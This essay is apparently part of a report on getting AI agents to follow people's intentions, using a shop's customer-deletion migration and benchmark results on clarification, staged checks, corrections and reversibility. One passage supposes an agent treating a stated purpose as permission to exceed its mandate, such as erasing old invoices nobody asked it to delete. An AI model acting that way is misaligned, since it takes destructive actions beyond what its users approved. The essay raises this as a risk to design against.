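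How far an agent shares people's practices is harder to judge. It has learned from their writing, so it usually interprets words the way they do. But models also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as explaining a rhyme scheme correctly and then rhyming "out" with "soft". A trial run on fifty customers, like testing the pupil up to 1,000, can miss a misunderstanding that only shows up in later cases.

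### Forty decisions

So far the manager has asked for one deletion. Now suppose they ask the agent to handle the whole migration. It has to decide what to do with duplicate accounts, half-used gift cards, customers with two addresses, reviews by people whose accounts are closing, and so on. Say there are 40 such decisions, and each has a 98% chance of suiting the manager, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is:

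0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45

A careful restatement might settle ten of them in advance. If the manager gets those ten right, 30 are left:

0.98³⁰ = 0.55

| Decisions settled in advance | Chance that all 40 suit the manager |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 82% |
| 35 | 90% |

Settling 35 decisions in advance would take a very long document, and people tend to miss things when they have to confirm long documents. Fewer decisions need settling if the agent can tell which ones are doubtful. Suppose that ten of the 40 each have only a 93% chance of suiting the manager and the other 30 each have a 99.7% chance. The chance that all 40 are right is then about 44%, almost the same as before, but settling the ten doubtful ones raises it to 91%.

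Real decisions aren't independent either. An agent that thinks the shop wants to save storage, when the shop actually wants to keep its customers' trust, may make the wrong decisions about the gift cards, the reviews and the duplicates. But correcting that one misunderstanding can fix several decisions. A poor decision about phone number formats also matters far less than one about gift cards.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much clarifying instructions can help in practice, and how much it leaves unsolved. The researchers had agents do each desktop task three times and measured the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded every time. They tried clarifying the instructions beforehand. Separately, they let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, telling it either only that it had failed or what was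 wrong.

| What the agent received | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries with a bare message | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries with feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

In one task, the agent had to use Google Scholar to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table. The clarified version named the file, listed the six columns in order, and explained which of the citation figures to use and where to find the link to the most-cited paper.

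The researchers based the clarifications on the program that marked the tasks, so they knew exactly what it would check. A manager normally couldn't write instructions like that, so GPT-5 would probably gain less from an ordinary restatement than this rise from 0.454 to 0.576. Even with the clarifications, GPT-5 failed at least once on 42% of the tasks, so much of its unreliability must come from something other than unclear instructions.

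The feedback also came from a language model playing the user, which had inside information about each task and always gave feedback when the agent had failed. A real person would sometimes miss the failure or describe it badly. Much of the improvement came from having more attempts, since a bare message raised GPT-5's rate to 0.557, and the content of the feedback raised it further to 0.632. The result is still encouraging for tasks the agent can safely redo, because it suggests that people can usefully add requirements after seeing a failed attempt.

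### Stating the purpose

If the manager can't foresee every case, they can tell the agent what the deletion is for. They might say, "Keep accounts that nobody uses out of the new system, but don't lose anything we might need to deal with a customer." This doesn't mention disputes, but an agent that finds an open refund in a customer's record could still work out that it should keep the record. Army officers state the purpose of an order for the same reason.

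One sentence of this kind can influence many of the 40 decisions, including ones nobody has thought of. It takes the manager little effort to write, as long as they know the purpose. The bigger drawback is that the agent has to use its judgement, which makes its work harder to predict, and no program can check whether the shop "might need to deal with" someone. The agent might also take the purpose as permission to do more than the manager asked, such as erasing old invoices because nobody uses those either.

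The shop can limit this risk by letting the agent use the purpose as a reason to keep a record and ask about it, but not as a reason to delete anything outside the approved list. The agent will then have a longer list of questions at the end.

### Working in stages

The manager can also divide the migration into stages and check the result of each before the agent starts the next. With 40 decisions in four stages of ten, each stage has an 82% chance of being entirely right. If the manager notices 60% of the unsuitable decisions and corrects them properly, the chance that all 40 end up right rises from 45% to 73%. The manager also doesn't have to imagine the decisions in advance, because they can look at a merged account and see that it has the wrong address.

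Timing makes a large difference. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave an agent tasks with a missing detail, then supplied it at different points during the work in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned". The table gives the chance of at least one success in three runs on one set of tasks. A missing goal means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it didn't know which file or data to use.

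| When the agent received the missing detail | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The paper explains this with a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the missing detail)

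Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so its work before it learns the goal is mostly wasted. The paper concludes that details about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task, but that looks optimistic given its own figures. When the details arrived 30% of the way through, they recovered only about an eighth of the performance lost without them. Some of these results come from very few tasks, so exactly how the benefit declines is uncertain.

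Telling an agent about a missing constraint can help even late in a task. In a set of software tasks, agents that learned of one 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it. It is likewise worth telling the shop's agent about the disputes late, provided it hasn't deleted anything yet. The paper's claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none doesn't fit constraints, though it does fit inputs, where a detail arriving at 90% seems to have done more harm than good.

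So the first check should come very early and should be about the goal. The manager also shouldn't leave the timing to the agent. When the researchers let agents decide for themselves whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues note that each check interrupts the user and keeps the agent waiting, and that people lose trust in an agent that asks too much. If the manager is in meetings until four, an agent that asks a question at ten can lose most of the day. Agents can adjust to this to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described the user as ready to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. In the second case, each question helped more on average,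 but the model completed less of the work correctly.

### Learning from corrections

A manager who corrects an agent would like it to remember the correction next time. Remembering corrections suits requirements that people recognise when they see them broken, but a correction often doesn't say what the person wants. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified a coding agent's work. In 135 of them, the person pointed out a problem without stating what the result should be.

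The LiveAsset system is meant to fill this gap by comparing the work before the correction, the correction and the revised work. In the paper's example, an agent writes a review of a hair styler. The user asks how the styler helps on busy mornings, and later objects to a made-up claim that it saves ten minutes. The system learns to connect a product's features to the user's routine, and to leave a blank for any personal experience it has no information about.

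Each requirement it learns has a condition for when it applies and a test of whether the agent has met it:

if α(q, y) = 1, then β(q, y) must be 1

Here q is the request and y is what the agent has done. For the shop, α could be "the task removes customers" and β could be "none of them has an open dispute". The condition α matters because requiring β would be a nuisance in other tasks. If the manager asks for a list of everyone who bought a kettle, disputes shouldn't affect who is on it.

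LiveAsset outperformed other ways of storing experience on five sets of tasks. The corrections came from simulated users that knew the marking criteria and usually raised one problem, or a few related ones, at a time. Real people are less orderly in their corrections. Suppose the manager looks at a preview and writes, "Why is Mrs Okafor on this list?" She has an open refund, has spent thousands of pounds over the years, and is the owner's aunt. Taking her off the list satisfies the manager whichever reason they had in mind, so unless the agent asks, it may learn to protect big spenders and go on deleting people with open refunds.

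Someone also has to spend time reviewing the corrections an agent stores. Liu and colleagues give examples of agents that ignored a stored instruction, retrieved an outdated one, or turned a correction into the wrong rule. And the agent has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it, which is acceptable for a draft email but not for a permanent deletion.

### Keeping steps reversible

Retries and corrections depend on being able to undo the first attempt, and people seem to sense this. Some of the web users Guo and colleagues studied stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo.

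The shop can make most of the deletion reversible. The agent marks the accounts as closed and leaves them out of the new system, and the shop archives them for 90 days. If a customer phones in the third week about a refund, staff can restore the record, add disputes to the rule and look for similar records. This is the only one of the four approaches that protects the shop against a requirement that neither the manager nor the agent has thought of and that leaves no trace in the data.

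The shop has to pay for storing the archive, keep it secure, and give staff a tested way to restore accounts. Some customers may have asked the shop to erase their data, and keeping it in an archive could break the shop's promise to them. Some steps can't be reversed, such as emailing 40,000 people about their closed accounts, so the agent should leave those until last.

A grace period also works only if someone notices the problem before the period ends. A customer waiting for a refund will probably complain within 90 days, but an auditor may not ask for the invoices until next year.
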